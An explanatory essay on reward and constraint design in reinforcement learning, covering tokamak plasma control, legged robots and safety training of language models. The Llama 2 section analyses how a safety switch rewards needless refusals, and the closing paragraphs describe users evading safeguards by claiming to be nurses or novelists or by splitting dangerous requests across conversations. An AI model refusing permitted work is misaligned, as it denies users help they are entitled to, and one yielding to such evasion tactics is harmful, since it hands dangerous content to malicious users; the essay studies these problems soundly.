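Ending a run safely is a separate problem, because the plasma can disrupt while its current is falling. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) gives a full formula for this phase, for a Swiss tokamak:

r = −c_time − c_W × W − c_I × I − Σ c_soft × s_i − Σ c_hard × h_i

W is the energy in the plasma and I is its current, so the agent loses less reward as the plasma becomes less dangerous. The terms s_i and h_i apply when the plasma breaks limits engineers set on quantities linked to disruptions, such as density. The penalty is small for breaking a soft limit and large for breaking a hard one.

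The penalties apply only when the probability of breaking a limit exceeds 5 percent, so a plan with a 4 percent chance of breaking a hard limit receives no penalty for it. If a plan had an independent 4 percent chance of breaking each of six limits, it would break at least one of them 22 percent of the time and still receive no penalty.

What counts as failure changes partway through starting up a plasma. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The plasma normally touches the inner wall at first, and part of the reward even encourages it to do so symmetrically. Later, the magnetic field holds the plasma clear of the wall, a state engineers call diverted. After that, touching the wall ends the episode.

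Each part of the reward measures an error d, such as the distance from the target current, and converts it into a score

r_k = 1/(1 + (d/w)²)

where w is the error that scores one half. The method then combines the scores into an average that gives most weight to the worst one, with weights proportional to exp(−5r_k). Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.33, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average, so the agent can't make up for a poor score with a good one.

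Improving a score can lower the combined reward under this formula, which Adishchev and colleagues do not mention. If the better score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the combined reward rises slightly, to 0.34. Improving any score that is more than 0.2 above the combined reward lowers it, because doing so shifts weight to the poor scores. The effect is small here, but a designer who wants a true minimum should use a formula without it.

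The agent also receives an extra point at every step once the plasma is diverted, because otherwise it could earn a good reward by leaving the plasma against the wall. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, perfect control is worth about 100 points with the plasma against the wall and 200 with it diverted. Ignoring the time the change takes, the agent should try to divert the plasma whenever the chance of success is above about one half. That much risk is acceptable in a simulator, and Adishchev and colleagues intend the controller for planning experiments offline.

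The controller reached the diverted state in 86 percent of 1,024 simulated start-ups and still held it at the end in 58 percent. For the highest target currents, it held the state to the end in only 28 percent. Adishchev and colleagues think many of those targets are impossible without extra heating, so the controller may not have caused all the failures. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) has the simplest recent design. It also uses a simulator and gives a flat reward of −1 for any failed step.

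### Walking robots: limits instead of weights

A motor's torque limit is on its data sheet, so nobody has to predict where the danger begins. Engineers have nevertheless usually put such limits into a weighted sum of rewards. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, count between 6 and 14 reward terms in five earlier controllers for legged robots, and say that tuning the weights often takes months. Their own reward has three terms:

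r = −k_c × (error in speed and turning)² − k_τ × (torque)² − k_s × (changes in the commands)²

Kim and colleagues express everything else as 11 constraints. Six limit how often something undesirable happens, such as the body hitting the ground. The other five limit an average, such as how fast the feet slide while touching the ground. The robot's description file supplies the limits for joint speed and torque, while the engineer chooses others by judgement. For Atlas, a two-legged robot, they set the range of the hip joints by watching videos of it walking.

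Training adds a term for each constraint to the expected return:

log(d − J_C)/t

Here J_C is the expected cost, d is its limit and t is a setting. The term falls steeply as the cost approaches the limit. It acts like a multiplier of 1/(t × margin), where the margin is d − J_C. With t = 100, the penalty per unit for a small increase in cost is 0.01 when the margin is 1, and 1 when the margin is 0.01. The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so the method temporarily raises the limit for a policy that breaks it.

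The designer still has to choose t. A four-legged robot called Raibo stayed within every limit with t = 100. With t = 1,000, its average unwanted body motion was 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. With t = 10, it stayed much further inside its limits than necessary.

Kim and colleagues trained seven robots weighing between 11 and 135 kg. The only reward weight they changed between robots was the one for torque. They also adjusted several limits to suit each robot's size and shape, but a limit such as a minimum foot lift of 7 cm is easier to adapt to a smaller robot than a reward weight with no physical meaning.

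In 25 minutes of walking outdoors, Raibo's costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025. But these costs are averages over the 12 joints as well as over time. A robot could meet the limit even with one joint out of range 30 percent of the time, which might wear out that joint.

### Walking robots: ending the reward early

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, enforce limits by reducing the reward that the robot can still earn. When the robot breaks a limit, the training algorithm treats the episode as ending with probability

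δ = p_max × (size of the violation)/(largest recent violation)

and uses the highest δ if the robot breaks several limits at once. The simulation continues, but the current reward and all later ones count for only 1 − δ of their value.

Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton metres, a motor applies 4, the largest recent excess was 2 and p_max is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, so this one violation reduces the rest of the return by an eighth. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that repeated the violation at every step would keep less than 7 percent of its return. As training reduces the largest violations, a violation of the same size produces a larger δ, so the rule automatically becomes stricter.

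This works only if rewards are positive, since otherwise the robot would gain by ending the episode. Rewards are positive on the two-state road, and a small δ is enough. At p = 0.01, the car slows down if going in Hazard has a δ above about 0.043. The penalty is a share of the future reward, so unlike a fixed crash penalty, it doubles if the designer doubles every reward.

Always ending the episode when the robot violates a limit is a much older idea, but it failed completely here. A robot that has not yet learned to walk always breaks some limit, so it never receives reward to learn from. Chane-Sane and colleagues instead raise p_max from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most limits, and set it to 1 for knee and body collisions and for hitting the ground too hard.

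In simulation on flat ground, CaT earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues' own implementation of a rival constraint method earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 percent of the time. They did not compare CaT with a well-tuned weighted sum. Designers still use penalties, as in the 2026 methods by Qian and colleagues and by Ségas and colleagues for keeping a robot's motors cool.

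CaT also includes limits on style, such as keeping the body level. These apply only on flat ground, which the program recognizes by how little the height of the terrain varies around the robot. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained another version with the style limits always on, and tested both on a real four-legged robot, with 40 attempts at each obstacle:

| Obstacle | Success, style limits always on | Success, style limits on flat ground only |
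|---|---|---|
| Stairs from the front | 50% | 100% |
| Stairs sideways | 40% | 42.5% |
| Slope | 30% | 97.5% |
| High platform | 17.5% | 77.5% |

The robot with conditional limits also exceeded its torque limit less often, 0.5 percent of the time compared with 3.7 percent for the unconditional version. This is unusually direct evidence for making a rule depend on the state, because the two versions differ only in when the style limits apply. The unconditional rule conflicted with the task because a robot cannot climb a platform while keeping its body level. However, the terrain measurements came from cameras around the room, and a robot outdoors would have to measure the terrain itself.

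### Language models: the prompt as the state

For a language model, the prompt can be treated as the state and the answer as the action. Explaining how a lock works is a good answer to a student but may be a bad one to someone who has just described a planned burglary. Developers usually train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer.

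Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The rule for combining them was an explicit switch:

- If the prompt is marked as risky, or the answer's safety score is below a threshold, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a careful answer scores 0.85 and 0.8. The reward is higher for the careful answer on an ordinary prompt, where only helpfulness counts, but higher for the refusal on a risky prompt, where only safety counts. The switch therefore encourages needless refusals wherever the safety model rates a refusal even slightly safer than a good answer. Meta mixed 10 percent helpfulness data into the safety model's training data, which may reduce this effect.

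*Safe RLHF* (2023) keeps cost separate from reward and limits it with a multiplier. The cost model learns from people's judgments of which of two answers is more harmful and whether each is safe. A positive cost means an answer is unsafe, a negative cost means it is safe, and zero is the cost of an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary. Under the usual formula for such comparisons, an answer with cost C is more harmful than the imaginary one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−C)), which is 88 percent for a cost of 2 and 27 percent for a cost of −1.

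*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives two examples of the cost model rating harmless answers as unsafe. It attributes these errors to the comparisons, because people must pick one answer as more harmful even when both are harmless. But a comparison only requires one cost to be higher than the other, so costs of −3 and −1 satisfy it while marking both answers as safe, and the safety labels push the model towards such values. The examples show that the trained model makes mistakes, but they don't show that the method makes them unavoidable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the cost model with a classifier trained directly on labels, and the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

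Because these costs can be negative, a very safe answer can offset a harmful one when the limit applies to the average. For example, costs of −3 and 2 average −0.5. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety separately for each prompt and answer, as a cost of zero or less. Counting every negative cost as zero before averaging prevents this offsetting.

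*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) instead sets a probabilistic limit on harm. Its plots of test answers use the trained cost model to measure harm, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the model scores it as safe. Any guarantee based on these scores is therefore limited by their accuracy.

### Language models: judging the answer instead of the request

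OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) judges safety by the model's answer rather than the user's prompt. The reward penalizes an unsafe answer in proportion to the severity of the harm. It also increases with helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. A model can therefore receive some reward for a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details, whereas older training taught it to either comply or refuse.

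OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI's controlled experiments, which had similar results, are better evidence that the reward caused the improvements.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests a model should answer and those it should refuse, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

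A calculation shows why partial answers help. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask want to avoid the danger, but a fraction q want to cause it. Assume that a full answer, with quantities, does 1 unit of good if the user is honest and 100 units of harm if the user is malicious. A partial answer, which only says what to keep apart, does 0.7 units of good or 5 units of harm. A refusal does no good and no harm.

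If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse once q is above about 1 percent. If it can also give the partial answer, it should answer fully when q is below about 0.3 percent, partially when q is between 0.3 and 12 percent, and refuse only above that.

Here q corresponds to the crash probability p in driving, but training cannot reveal it in the same way. A simulated car learns p by crashing, and a tokamak's sensors detect a tearing mode within milliseconds. When a language model gives a dangerous answer, any harm happens later and elsewhere. The training algorithm never observes it, so the people who label answers, or the model that scores them, have to guess q.

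Language models also work from an incomplete state, because a prompt may not reveal the user's intention. Two users can send the same words with opposite intentions, and a reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer must score the same answer equally for both. Judging the answer avoids having to infer each user's intention, but how harmful the answer is still depends on what people are likely to do with it.

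Unlike a road hazard, a user whose request fails can also change the prompt, for example by claiming to be a nurse or a novelist, and try again. If a model answers more freely when people say they are nurses, more malicious users will say so, and the designer's estimate of q for self-described nurses becomes too low. A user can also split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Each answer may then earn a high safety score, because the danger shows only in a state that includes the answers the user already has.
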